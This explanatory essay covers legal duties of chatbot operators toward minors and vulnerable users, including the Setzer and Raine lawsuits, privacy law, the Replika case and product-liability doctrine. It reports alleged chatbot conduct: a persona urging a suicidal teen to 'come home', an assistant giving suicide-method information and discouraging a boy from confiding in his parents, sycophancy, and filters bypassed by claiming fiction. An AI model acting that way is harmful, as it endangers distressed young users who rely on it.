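# Chatbot safety for minors and emotionally vulnerable users as a product-design duty

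## What companion chatbots are and the deaths that changed the law

A companion chatbot is an AI system that converses in a human-like way and can sustain a relationship with a user over many sessions. Some companies build products for this purpose, including Character.AI, which two former Google engineers founded in 2021. Its users write a description and a greeting for a character, often one from fiction, and publish it for other people to talk to. Each character runs on a large language model, which is software that has learned from a very large amount of text to predict what comes next. The model writes the character's replies by making these predictions one word at a time.

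General-purpose assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini run on the same kind of model as companion chatbots. People use them to fix an essay or plan a trip, but they can also tell the assistant they are lonely and get a reply in the same friendly tone. A student who starts by asking for homework help can end up talking to the assistant every night. Among US adults who use the internet, 27% have social interactions with assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Copilot, according to the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026). For this reason, many legal definitions of a companion chatbot also cover general-purpose assistants. Of the two deaths that did most to prompt new laws, one involved a companion chatbot and the other a general-purpose assistant.

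### The parts that an operator controls

Most of these laws place duties on the operator, the company that makes a chatbot available to users. How a chatbot behaves depends on decisions companies make at several layers of the product.

A model that has only learned to predict text has no settled manner, so the developer's first step is to train it further. People or other programs score sample replies, and software adjusts the model towards the replies that score well. This stage produces warmth and most refusals. It can also produce sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests, because people often give high marks to replies that please them. A developer can instruct the scorers to mark sycophantic replies down. An operator that rents its model from another company has less control over this training, but it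 still chooses which model to rent.

Each conversation opens with a system prompt, which is a set of instructions that the operator writes and the user normally does not see. It may give the chatbot a name and personality, rule out certain subjects, or explain how to handle ambiguous requests. An operator can rewrite it in an afternoon without retraining the model. On Character.AI, character descriptions serve some of the same purposes, so users help design the chatbots, but the company decides which characters may stay on the site.

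Filters are programs, separate from the model, that scan users' messages and the model's replies and estimate how likely each is to concern a topic such as self-harm. The operator sets the score that triggers a response and chooses the response, which might be to block the reply, show a crisis line, end the conversation or alert a member of staff. Lowering the threshold catches more people in danger but also interrupts more people who are not, such as novelists and students writing about *Hamlet*.

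Operators also add persistent memory, which carries information about a user from one conversation into later ones. The model retains nothing when a conversation ends, so the operator's software saves notes and inserts them the next time. This is much of what makes a chatbot feel like someone who knows the user. The same notes could help keep the user safe if they recorded that the user had talked about suicide the week before. An operator therefore has to decide whether the product should remember anything and, if so, what.

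The last features are the notifications and the interface, which determine whether the app messages absent users to bring them back, reminds people that they are talking to software, suggests a break, or lets parents see anything.

Character.AI's history shows that these design choices can be changed. In December 2024, with lawsuits under way, the company introduced a separate model for users under 18, filters on both their messages and the replies, a notice after 60 minutes of continuous use, and clearer statements that its characters are not real people. In October 2025 it announced that it would bar minors from open-ended chat. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it would make its newer model, GPT-5, offer crisis resources more readily and give parents a way to monitor their children's use. These changes do not prove that making them earlier would have prevented a death, and some Character.AI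 users complained that the characters had become too restricted and had lost their personality. But both companies made the changes while keeping their products on the market, which makes it hard to describe the earlier settings as unavoidable.

### Use by young people

Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital ran an online survey of about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Gault reported in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026) that 82% had used AI to look up information, 68% to get advice and 33% as a companion. In most countries, those who had used AI as a companion most often rated the relationship as middling. Almost half of the Australians in this group called it high quality, compared with 12% of the Poles.

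Many children start using chatbots well before 15. Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that studies children's media, surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,211 people aged 9 to 17. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) reports that 36% of 9-year-olds and 73% of 13-year-olds had used one, although the most popular chatbots set a minimum age of 13. Among teenagers, 47% used AI in their free time at least weekly. These figures measure use, which is far from attachment. Only 11% of the teenagers who used AI said they enjoyed it "a lot", and 4% of the whole sample named ChatGPT as the one platform they could not live without.

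Estimates of how many young people turn to chatbots for comfort depend heavily on the question asked. In Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI*, a survey of 1,458 US teenagers aged 13 to 17 in autumn 2025, 64% used chatbots and 12% had gone to one for emotional support or advice. RAND, a research institute, asked more broadly about advice or help "when feeling sad, angry, nervous or stressed" and included people up to the age of 21. Its *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) reports a figure of 19.2%, up from 13.1% a year earlier.

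*Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (OPB, 2026) reports a much larger number from the Jed Foundation, a US suicide prevention charity. Of some 5,500 students aged 9 to 17, nearly two-thirds used chatbots both for schoolwork and either as companions or when stressed, lonely, anxious or overwhelmed. This figure combines companionship with use during many kinds of distress. The students also came from 21 schools and districts enrolled with the charity, so the result is not nationally representative. The range from 12% to 19% is a safer guide to emotional use in the United States.

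Even the lower figure means a great many teenagers. In the RAND survey of 1,009 people, 63.3% of those who had sought mental health advice from a chatbot had told nobody about it, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *1 in 5 youths, young adults seek mental health advice from AI*. For some of them, the chatbot's reply may be the only one they get. In a separate national survey of more than 1,300 people aged 13 to 24, the Jed Foundation and the research company Surgo Health found that 69% of those who used generative AI for their mental health used tools not designed for that purpose.

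None of these surveys settles whether chatbots make young people unhappy. Gallup found more loneliness among people who used AI as a friend, and the Jed Foundation found more past suicidal thoughts and attempts among students who used it when distressed, but lonely and distressed people may be more likely to seek it out. Anne Maheux, a developmental psychologist, told the US public broadcaster NPR, in the article OPB republished, that preliminary evidence points in both directions. The argument for a design duty depends only partly on the answer. If distress drives young people to chatbots, operators have distressed young users whether or not the product caused the distress.

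### Sewell Setzer and Character.AI

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. For several months he had been messaging a Character.AI chatbot modelled on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October.

Garcia alleged that her son had formed an intense attachment to the chatbot and withdrawn from the people around him, and that in their last exchanges, after he had expressed suicidal thoughts, the character urged him to come home to it. She blamed the product's design, claiming that Character.AI had built in addictive features to keep users engaged and had put a "dangerous and untested" product on the market without adequate safeguards. In terms of the layers above, she objected to a persona that returned a child's affection and to the lack of any safeguard outside the persona that would step in when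 the child was in danger.

A federal judge let the suit proceed in May 2025. In January 2026 Character.AI agreed to settle it, along with related cases, on undisclosed financial terms. Google, which had hired Character.AI's chief executive and licensed its technology in 2024, joined the settlement. Because the case settled, no court decided whether the chatbot Sewell used contributed to his death, and his mother's claim that its design was a cause remains an allegation.

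### Adam Raine and ChatGPT

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, found long conversations with ChatGPT on his phone, and on 26 August 2025 they sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco County Superior Court. The case is pending.

According to his parents, Adam began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and started telling it about his suicidal thoughts that November. At first it encouraged him to think positively. They allege that from January 2025 it gave him information about suicide methods. They say it told him more than once to seek help, but at other times discouraged him from confiding in his parents and presented itself as understanding him better than his family did.

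Their complaint reaches into nearly every layer of the product. The Raines allege that OpenAI:

- instructed ChatGPT to "assume best intentions" on the user's part, which overrode a safeguard that would have sent him to crisis resources;
- ran a monitoring system that scored his messages for self-harm and flagged them repeatedly, and then did nothing with the flags;
- removed a protocol that ended conversations automatically when the system detected suicidal thoughts or planning;
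- added human-like language and a show of empathy that raised engagement and led users to become attached;
- cut short the safety testing of GPT-4o, the model Adam used, to release it early.

OpenAI called the death "devastating" and denied responsibility. It answered in November 2025 that Adam had had suicidal thoughts for several years before he used ChatGPT, had found information about suicide elsewhere, and had got past warnings by claiming to be writing a character. It also argued that he had broken its terms of use, and said ChatGPT had directed him more than 100 times to crisis resources or to people he trusted.

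The two sides are arguing over the same logs, and their accounts overlap more than the tone of the filings suggests. A chatbot can give a crisis line a hundred times and still, in other replies, discourage a boy from talking to his mother. OpenAI has acknowledged that ChatGPT may respond properly at first and that its safeguards can weaken over a long conversation, but it was describing the product in general. No court has yet decided whether the safeguards failed Adam in the way his parents describe, or whether a different design would have changed what he did.

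The OpenAI case also extended concern beyond role-play apps like the one Sewell used, which a legislature could restrict without affecting other chatbots. Adam used ChatGPT, the best-known AI assistant, and his parents say he began using it for help with schoolwork.

### From the first lawsuit to the state laws

Families have linked earlier deaths to chatbots, including those of a Belgian man in March 2023 and Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old in Colorado, in November 2023. The legal response began with Garcia's suit.

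- **October 2024:** Megan Garcia sues Character.AI.
- **December 2024:** Two Texas families sue Character.AI, one of them over the self-harm of a 17-year-old son. The company announces its separate model for minors.
- **May 2025:** A federal judge allows Garcia's case to go ahead.
- **August 2025:** The Raines sue OpenAI.
- **September 2025:** Garcia and the Raines testify before Congress.
- **October 2025:** California's governor signs SB 243, a law on companion chatbots. Character.AI announces that it will bar under-18s from its chatbots from 25 November.
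- **November 2025:** Two legal groups file further wrongful-death suits against OpenAI, over a 17-year-old and several adults.
- **January 2026:** Character.AI and Google agree to settle with Garcia and other families. Kentucky's attorney general sues Character.AI's parent company under consumer-protection and other laws.
- **October 2026:** Character.AI files for bankruptcy and cites potential liability from litigation among its reasons. Disney agrees to buy some of its assets for $20 million.
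- **Late 2026:** Operators prepare for the chatbot laws that state legislatures have passed during the year, many of which take effect in 2027.

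## How a design duty differs from a privacy rule

Before these lawsuits, most laws protecting children online concerned their personal data. A privacy rule governs how a company collects, uses, keeps and shares that data, and often permits a practice if the company has explained it and the user has accepted it. A design duty governs how the company builds the product and how the product behaves.

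An operator can meet every privacy rule and still fail a child badly. Suppose a chatbot encourages a 12-year-old to keep suicidal thoughts secret from her parents. The operator may still have described its data practices accurately, obtained the parents' consent, kept the conversation secure and deleted it on time, because none of those requirements covers what the chatbot says to her.

### What privacy law requires

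The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to almost any company that handles personal data. A company needs one of six legal grounds for each use of the data, such as consent, a contract with the user or the company's legitimate interests. It must tell people in plain language what it does with their data and why. It may use the data only for those stated purposes or compatible ones, collect only what those purposes require, and keep data that identifies a person only as long as the purposes require. Users can ask for a copy, object to some uses and in many cases have the data deleted. Using health information requires a further justification, usually explicit consent, and people tell chatbots a great deal about their health.

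The United States has no general federal equivalent. Its main federal law on children's data is the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 (COPPA), which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces. COPPA covers online services that target children under 13, and services whose operators actually know that a user is under 13. Before collecting a child's data, the operator must tell the parent what it wants to collect and get verifiable consent, for example through a signed form, a card payment or a video call with trained staff. Parents can review the data the operator holds and have it deleted. Amendments that operators had to follow from April 2026 forbid keeping children's data indefinitely and require separate consent for most disclosures to other companies. The FTC considers disclosures for training AI to be among those that need separate consent.

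COPPA does a good deal for a nine-year-old whose parents set up the account, but it did nothing for Sewell Setzer, who was 14, or Adam Raine, who was 16. It is also weak when a child lies about her age, because the operator of a general-purpose assistant that asks users to confirm they are 13 can say it did not know she was younger. If she later tells the chatbot that she is in fourth grade, the operator's software has received the information, but perhaps no employee has read it. Congress had no reason in 1998 to decide whether that counts as actual knowledge.

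### The two kinds of rule compared

| | Privacy rule | Design duty |
|---|---|---|
| What it regulates | Flows of personal data | The chatbot's replies and the features around them |
| When it applies | When the operator collects, uses, keeps or shares data | Before launch and throughout each conversation |
| Effect of consent | Often makes the practice lawful | Usually none |
| Injury | Loss of control over data, even if nothing else follows | Usually physical, psychological or financial harm |
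| Evidence | Privacy notices, sign-up screens, storage records | Chat logs, test conversations, system prompts, safety flags |
| Remedy | Valid consent, deletion, a halt to processing | A change to the model, filters or features; damages |

The largest practical difference is consent. A parent can sensibly agree to a company storing a child's messages, but not to its chatbot encouraging self-harm. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), a bill on AI companions for minors, accordingly voids any contract term that waives an operator's liability under it. Legislators also have doubts about consent to the relationship itself. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), an analysis of a proposed chatbot law, quotes an essay on whether people can meaningfully consent to a relationship with an AI when for many the alternative is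 nothing. There is more reason for doubt with a lonely 13-year-old than with an adult who knows what the product is and likes it.

The two kinds of claim also differ in what a family has to prove. In *Carrier v. OpenAI* (2026), Kristie Carrier sued over the death of Alice Carrier and pleaded defective design, failure to warn, negligence, unfair competition and wrongful death, but no privacy claim. For most of these claims, Carrier will have to connect the product to the death, which is hard. A privacy plaintiff can treat the taking of the data as the injury, without showing further harm. The California proposal, as it stood in April 2026, defined "covered harm" to include severe and reasonably foreseeable psychological harm to a child as well as a highly offensive intrusion on privacy.

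Investigators can find many privacy breaches by reading the privacy policy and trying to open an account. A chatbot's behaviour is harder to check because the same message can produce a safe reply one time and a dangerous one the next, so investigators need logs or many test conversations.

Privacy remedies can be severe. In 2022 the FTC made WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, destroy algorithms it had built with data it had unlawfully collected from children. But an operator that deletes a model can still train another on lawfully obtained data and have it talk to users the same way. The New York bill includes this remedy in a design law, allowing a court to order the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it.

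### One disclosure under both

Suppose a 15-year-old tells a chatbot on Monday that her friends have dropped her and that she dreads going to school. The operator's memory feature saves this. When she types on Tuesday that she is going to bed, the chatbot brings up her friends and asks whether she really wants to be alone with those thoughts, and she stays for another hour.

COPPA does not apply, because she is over 12. California's general privacy law requires a company to get her agreement before it sells her data or shares it for targeted advertising, but this operator used the note itself without doing either.

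The GDPR goes further. The operator needs a legal ground for storing the note. If it relies on consent, she can give it herself in Italy, where the minimum age is 14, but not in Germany, where it is 16. If the note reveals something about her mental health, the operator probably needs explicit consent. The GDPR's limit on the purposes for which data can be used looks like her most promising protection, since she presumably did not confide in the chatbot so that it could keep her up. But an operator that has told its users it stores information "to personalise conversations" will say that Tuesday's reply did this. She can also ask the operator to delete the note, if she knows it exists and thinks to ask.

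A design duty can regulate Tuesday's reply directly, whether or not she consented to it, depending on how the legislature wrote the duty. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's summary, California's SB 243 requires a referral to a crisis service when a user expresses suicidal thoughts, and a reminder at least every three hours for a user the operator knows is a minor. She has not mentioned suicide and she left after an hour, so the operator has broken neither requirement. The New York bill comes much closer to covering the reply, because it bars the reuse of a minor's personal disclosures after twelve hours or from an earlier session.

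Only a privacy rule covers what happens to the note. If a rule had forbidden Tuesday's reply outright, the operator could have complied by having the chatbot simply wish her goodnight, and could still have kept the note for ten years, trained its next model on it or lost it to a hacker.

### Design codes, which began as data protection

Age-appropriate design codes fall between privacy rules and design duties. At the urging of the peer Beeban Kidron, the UK Parliament used the Data Protection Act 2018 to require the Information Commissioner, the country's privacy regulator, to write one. The resulting Children's Code has applied in full since September 2021. It covers online services that under-18s are likely to use, so it protects teenagers who are above COPPA's age limit, and a company cannot avoid it by saying it was not aiming at children.

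Several of the code's fifteen standards restate ordinary data protection rules, such as collecting as little data as possible, while others concern the product. Settings must give a child high privacy by default, and profiling must be off by default unless the company has a compelling reason. Companies may not use nudges (interface tricks that steer a choice) to get children to give up unnecessary data or weaken their protections. They also may not use children's data in ways shown to harm children's wellbeing, and the related guidance discusses features that keep children engaged.

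In each case, the reasoning starts from data but leads to something close to a design duty. The connection is even closer for chatbots. A social network can hold a child's attention with videos while learning fairly little from her own words, but a child who keeps talking to a chatbot keeps giving it data. A chatbot's plea to stay is therefore arguably also a nudge to disclose more. The regulator would have to make that argument under a privacy rule, but not if the law simply banned such pleas.

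In 2022, California adopted a code modeled on Britain's. It moved a step further from data protection by asking companies to consider whether a product's design could harm children. The trade group NetChoice has fought the code in court since December of that year.

### Italy's case against Replika

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, tested the limits of privacy law when it acted against Replika, a companion chatbot operated by the American company Luka. Replika's users can set up a virtual friend, therapist, romantic partner or mentor.

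The Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 febbraio 2023* (2023), an emergency order, reads at first like a complaint about product safety. Journalists had tested Replika and found that it gave children replies wholly unsuited to their age. The app asked new users for their name, email address and gender, but not their age, and did not block those who said they were minors. Luka advertised it as a way to improve mood and calm anxiety, and the Garante thought that features that affect mood could increase the risk to fragile users.

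The authority then had to frame these concerns as breaches of the GDPR. It found that the privacy policy did not explain how Luka used children's data, and that Luka could not rely on a contract as its legal ground because Italian law does not let minors make contracts of this kind. It ordered Luka to stop processing the data of everyone in Italy, adults included. A chatbot cannot answer a message without processing it, so the order amounted to a ban, and Luka blocked access from Italy.

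In June 2023 the authority agreed to lift the order on conditions that included an age gate and a plan for users to flag inappropriate replies. Its final decision, the Garante's *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025), shows most clearly how privacy law was stretched. Luka said that Replika was for adults, so holding any data about minors went beyond its stated purpose and breached the rule on collecting no more than necessary. By failing to check ages, Luka also failed to build data protection into the product. The authority treated the unsuitable replies as one of the risks to which this failure exposed children.

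This argument is ingenious, but it depends heavily on Luka's own statement that minors were not allowed. An operator that openly welcomed teenagers would not face the same argument about excess data, even if its chatbot spoke to them in the same way. The authority also dropped the charge that Luka had broken the rules on children's consent, reasoning that Luka did not offer the service to children.

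The authority's orders concern the privacy policy and the age checks. Luka had to provide the policy in a language other than English, state how long it kept data, and correct a misleading passage about transfers to the United States. It also had to stop users from getting past the age gate in a private browser window, and from keeping an account if they later entered a child's date of birth. None of the orders covers how Replika should answer a distressed person. The authority welcomed the button for flagging replies but could not establish what happened after someone pressed it. It fined Luka €5 million, according to the Garante's press release *AI* (2025), which notes a pending appeal.

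In March 2026 a court in Rome annulled a €15 million fine that Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, had imposed on OpenAI, partly over the lack of age checks in ChatGPT. The court based its ruling almost entirely on a procedural point, according to PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close*, so the ruling is poor evidence that the GDPR does not fit chatbots. It does suggest that operators have had little to fear from final penalties. *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (Cross-Border Data Forum, 2026) reports that no other European authority had published a final decision on ChatGPT's launch at the time of the ruling.

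### The class action over children's data

On 13 October 2026 a Hawaii mother sued OpenAI in federal court in San Francisco on behalf of her daughter, 12, and her son, 16. Her proposed class covers everyone in the United States who accepted ChatGPT's terms while under 18 and then supplied data since November 2022.

*Hawaii Mother Sues OpenAI Over Children's Data* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that the girl began by asking about dinner and homework. Later she shared selfies because she was worried about acne, and asked what a normal weight was for her age. The mother blames ChatGPT's memory, its follow-up questions and its habit of mirroring a user's style for drawing out increasingly sensitive information. The Raines complain of much the same design features, but here the features matter because of the data they produced.

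COPPA does not let parents sue, so the class action described in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Sued in Federal Class Action Over Children's ChatGPT Data* (2026) relies on California law. Under one California statute, a child's statement that a parent has agreed does not count as consent. Another prevents minors from making certain contracts about property outside their immediate control, which the plaintiffs say includes their data. They argue that the terms of use, including the clause that sends disputes to private arbitration, were therefore void from the start, whatever age the child entered. The plaintiffs say they are the first to ask California's courts to apply these laws to an AI company. OpenAI had not yet answered the complaint when Bot Mutiny described it.

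The plaintiffs want a share of OpenAI's equity, or its cash value, in proportion to the amount of text each child contributed. They compare the company to a thief who makes wine from stolen grapes and should pay for the wine. If they won everything they ask for, OpenAI would owe a very large sum and have to obtain parents' consent properly, but ChatGPT could still ask 12-year-olds the same follow-up questions if their parents agreed.

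State enforcers have combined the two approaches. Eight attorneys general sued OpenAI the next day, mainly for claiming that a harmful product was safe. They also objected to its collection of children's data, and Montana alleged a breach of the state's privacy law (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). Florida had already combined the two complaints in its June suit, which describes ChatGPT as a tool that "feigns human compassion to collect their data with no parental oversight" (quoted in EPIC, *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026).

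### What privacy law can already do

Some people will object, with some reason, that this account understates what privacy law covers. A chatbot produces every reply by processing the user's words. The GDPR requires companies to process those words fairly and to build in safeguards against risks to people's rights, so on a generous reading it already covers what the chatbot says. It also limits profiling and the storage of sensitive notes, and the chatbot could not have given Tuesday's reply without the note.

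American privacy statutes have begun to cover design as well as data. Colorado amended its privacy act in 2024 to bar a service that knows a user is a minor from using a design feature to significantly extend that minor's use without consent. But the amendment still has the weakness of older privacy rules that rely on consent, because a 15-year-old can give that consent herself.

Weiner (2026), in *Kids' AI Chatbot Legislation Must Treat Both the Causes and Symptoms*, accepts safe design as the right goal but regards comprehensive data privacy and large penalties as the more immediate way to change companies' business models. Privacy regulators have also led companies to change their products without winning a final judgment. The Cross-Border Data Forum notes that within weeks of Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in 2023, OpenAI had added a privacy notice, an age check and a way for users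 to keep their data out of training.

The objection is strongest for harms that depend on stored data, such as an attachment that deepens because the chatbot remembers everything, or a notification timed to a user's low moods. It is much weaker for a first conversation, because a chatbot with no memory or user profile can still tell a child to keep a secret, and collecting less data about the child will not improve the reply. The generous reading of the GDPR might eventually cover such replies, but in the Replika case the authority considered unsuitable replies and ordered changes to the paperwork and the age checks.

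### Where the two conflict

An operator that must treat minors differently has to find out which users are minors, and methods of age assurance range from asking for a passport to analyzing how someone writes. If the operator must also respond to distress, it has to scan messages for signs of it. Both duties push operators to learn more about their users, including the many adults who are in no danger.

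The Replika decision contains this conflict. The Garante found that Luka held too much data about minors, but also faulted it for not analysing users' language well enough to tell which of them were minors. Better analysis involves inspecting everyone's conversations more closely.

The two demands can be reconciled because privacy law limits data to what a legitimate purpose requires, and protecting a child is such a purpose. It is harder to keep the data from being used for other purposes afterwards. For age checks, the New York State Senate bill bars operators from using the information for anything else and requires them to delete it immediately after the attempt, unless another law requires them to keep it. Operators must also offer at least one method that does not rely on government identification or that leaves the user anonymous to them.

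Distress is harder to handle this way because detecting it is useful only if the operator then acts, which is why the Raines complain about unused flags. Acting on a flag might mean having staff read the conversation, which users also object to. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports a proposed class action in which two ChatGPT users allege that OpenAI let people at outside companies review conversations without users' consent. An operator could reduce the intrusion by having software do the first scan, keeping only the resulting flag, and reserving human review for the most serious cases.

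Notifying a parent raises the same problem within the family. The April version of California's SB 1119 would have required operators to notify a parent within 12 hours when a linked child's account showed a substantial risk of serious harm. Many families would welcome this, but most of the young people in the RAND survey who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice had told no one, and some of them may stop asking if they expect the operator to tell their parents.

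## When a court can treat a chatbot as a defective product

Megan Garcia and the Raines sued mainly under product liability law, which lets an injured person recover damages from the company that made or sold a dangerous product. They did not need a law written for chatbots. Judges developed most of product liability law case by case, and each American state has its own version, so courts in Florida and California can reach different answers about the same chatbot.

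### What a family has to prove

Plaintiffs usually want strict liability, under which a manufacturer pays for injuries from a defective product even if it took reasonable care. Judge Carolyn Kuhl traced the history of this rule in the Los Angeles County Superior Court's *Social Media Cases* (2023). Once factories replaced craftsmen, buyers could no longer judge the person who made their goods. They often had no contract with the manufacturer and could rarely show what had gone wrong in its plant. Courts decided that manufacturers should bear the cost of these injuries because they were better able to prevent them and insure against them.

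Strict liability applies only to products. The American Law Institute, a group of judges, lawyers and scholars that publishes influential summaries of the law, defines a product as tangible property that a company distributes commercially for use or consumption. Electricity and some other intangible things also count if people buy and use them in a way similar enough to tangible property. Services do not count, so a patient whose surgeon makes a mistake has to prove the surgeon was careless.

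The family must also show a defect. A design defect is a flaw in a product's plan that makes every unit unreasonably dangerous. California courts recognise two tests for it.

Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when used in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way. A parent who lets a child use an assistant for homework presumably does not expect it to discourage the child from confiding in family. But California courts reserve this test for products that jurors can judge from everyday experience, and few people have firm expectations about how a language model behaves three hundred messages into a conversation. An operator can also lower expectations by warning people that its chatbot makes mistakes.

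Under the risk-benefit test, a design is defective if its dangers outweigh its advantages. Jurors consider how serious the injury could be, how likely it was, whether a safer design was feasible, and what expense or disadvantages that design would have brought the company and its users. Many states require the plaintiff to identify a reasonable alternative design, meaning a feasible version that would have reduced the harm at acceptable cost. California's rule is more favorable to plaintiffs because once they show that the design caused the injury, the company has to prove that the benefits outweighed the risks.

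A failure-to-warn claim concerns dangers that the company knew or should have known about and that users would not recognise themselves. Garcia said she would have kept her son off Character.AI if she had known about its dangers. Courts generally do not let a company rely on a warning when it could reasonably have made the product safer.

The family can sue for negligence whether or not the chatbot is a product. They must show that the operator owed the user a duty of care and failed to act as a reasonable company would have. Under Judge Learned Hand's 1947 formula, a company should take a precaution if the burden of taking it is less than the probability of the injury multiplied by the severity of the injury (B < P × L). Courts make a similar comparison when they apply the risk-benefit test to a product's design, but in a negligence case they judge the company's conduct, including any testing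 it skipped or warnings it ignored.

All of these claims require proof of causation. In California, the defect or carelessness must have been a "substantial factor" in the harm, though not necessarily the only cause. A family cannot succeed merely by showing that someone talked to a chatbot shortly before he died.

### Weighing one design choice

Suppose a 15-year-old has spent several weeks talking to a fictional character on a role-play app. One night she writes that she has been thinking about killing herself. The operator's filter gives the message a high score for suicide risk, but the operator has set it only to record scores. The character stays in its role, replies that it loves her and asks her not to leave.

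Her family's lawyers would challenge the decision to let the role-play continue. As an alternative, they could propose that the app replace the character's next reply when a score exceeds a certain threshold. The app would tell her plainly that she is talking to software, give her a crisis line, ask whether she is in immediate danger and pause the story.

The possible injury is death, and an operator that built a filter to detect that risk will find it difficult to argue that the injury was unforeseeable. It is also easy to show that a safer design is feasible, because the filter already works and the operator only has to make it trigger a response. Character.AI added filters for minors within two months of Garcia's suit. Federal rules of evidence generally prevent a plaintiff from using later improvements to prove that the earlier design was defective, but she can use them to show that a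 safer design was feasible if the company denies it.

The harder question is how many other conversations the change would disrupt. In a hypothetical case, the app hosts a million conversations a day, and 1,000 of them contain a real disclosure. If the filter catches 90% of these (900) and wrongly flags 1% of the other 999,000 (9,990), the app would interrupt about eleven harmless conversations for every real disclosure it caught.

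Whether that is acceptable depends on what the interruption involves. If it takes a minute, and a user who is writing a tragedy can say so and carry on, the harm is small compared with the risk of a death. If the operator locks the account for a week, the harm is much greater, and a lonely teenager may learn not to mention suicide again. The operator's best argument is that she may confide only in the character, so a sudden change of voice could feel like rejection. This is a reason to write the message kindly and keep the conversation open, but it does not justify keeping up the fiction. For a disclosure as clear as hers, the alternative looks better under almost any reasonable estimate of the risks. The balance is much closer for a vague remark about being tired of everything.

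The family would still have to prove that the pause might have changed what she did. If she had asked the character whether to tell her mother and it had told her not to, the logs would show a specific moment when a different design could have brought in someone to help. The family would have a much harder time proving their case if the character had said little about her disclosure and she had been in danger for years.

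### Separating design from content

The lawyers in this example would object more to the lack of an interruption than to the character's words. Plaintiffs learned this approach in the social-media cases. Most of what children see on Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube comes from other users, and federal law shields the companies from liability for it. Children and parents who sued the apps' owners therefore challenged features the companies had built themselves, such as endless feeds, notifications timed to draw children back, and age checks that relied on children telling the truth.

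In October 2023 Kuhl ruled that the platforms were not products because they were intangible and their algorithms gave each user a different experience, unlike identical factory-made goods. She also doubted that a jury could weigh the platforms' risks against their benefits, since the plaintiffs had listed 22 alternative designs but had not defined a social network's purpose.

Earlier courts had struggled with similar distinctions. A California court had allowed strict liability for an aviation chart that omitted the highest ground near an airport, but a federal appeals court had refused to apply it to a wild mushroom book whose readers had fallen ill. Kuhl thought neither the chart case nor the plaintiffs' other authorities established that a social network was a product.

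But she let the negligence claims go ahead, and held that neither Section 230 nor the First Amendment barred them. She wrote that, on the facts alleged, the harmful interactions were not "bugs" but "features" that the companies had chosen. Losing on strict liability hurt these plaintiffs less than it might seem, because strict liability matters most when a family cannot prove carelessness, and these families alleged that the companies knew what they were doing.

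In the parallel federal litigation, the platforms also argued that they were services. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, connects that litigation to Garcia's case because both courts examined what particular features did rather than treating all software alike.

In November 2025, a California judge again rejected the Section 230 defence and sent three cases to trial, the first scheduled for 27 January 2026 (Atkins, 2025, *Social Media Apps Must Face Jury After Section 230 Loss*). These were bellwether trials, which help both sides estimate what the remaining cases are worth. A verdict in one decides only that plaintiff's claim and does not bind judges in chatbot cases.

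In August 2026, Meta reached a settlement with state attorneys general that Bernard and Hendrix call a landmark. A settlement does not create a precedent, but it can encourage more suits. In October, eight attorneys general sued OpenAI, making claims that closely resembled those Meta had settled.

### What the judge decided in Garcia

Judge Anne Conway, of the federal court for the Middle District of Florida, applied this reasoning to chatbots on 21 May 2025 in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. She acknowledged that courts generally do not treat words and ideas as products and that they had disagreed about whether social networks are products. She held that Character.AI was a product to the extent that Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app rather than from the ideas or expressions within it.

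Garcia had complained about both the conversations, including sexual ones and what characters had said about suicide, and the design, which lacked age checks and a way to report problems. Conway connected the two, reasoning that the harmful conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects" (quoted in Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*). This helps plaintiffs a great deal, because a family can show that a missing age check exposed a child to a harmful conversation without having to show that the missing check hurt the child directly.

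*Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, criticises this distinction as illusory. Goldman argues that nobody can explain what is wrong with an app's design without discussing what the app does, and that design choices are themselves a form of expression. This argument is stronger for chatbots than for social networks, because a social network arranges videos that other people made, whereas an operator's training decisions affect every sentence its chatbot produces. But some parts of a chatbot are clearly design, such as a rule that sends high-risk messages to a crisis response, because they don't express the character's ideas.

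Conway also allowed Garcia's negligence and failure-to-warn claims to proceed, but dismissed a claim that the company had intentionally inflicted emotional distress. She let the claims against Google go forward on the theory that it had supplied a component of the product, because Garcia alleged that Google had helped build the underlying model and integrate it into the app. Goldman worries that this theory could make any company that licenses a model responsible for whatever its customers build, which might lead developers to stop licensing their models.

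Her free speech ruling was narrower than many summaries suggest. Character.AI argued that its users had a First Amendment right to receive the characters' messages. Conway let the company raise its users' rights but was "not prepared to hold" that the model's output was speech "at this stage". She left open whether the output was speech and whether the Constitution protected it. She found that the company had not yet explained why "words strung together by an LLM" were speech, and it could have tried again once both sides had produced evidence. Goldman thinks that words strung together are speech by definition, and that the only real question is whose speech they are.

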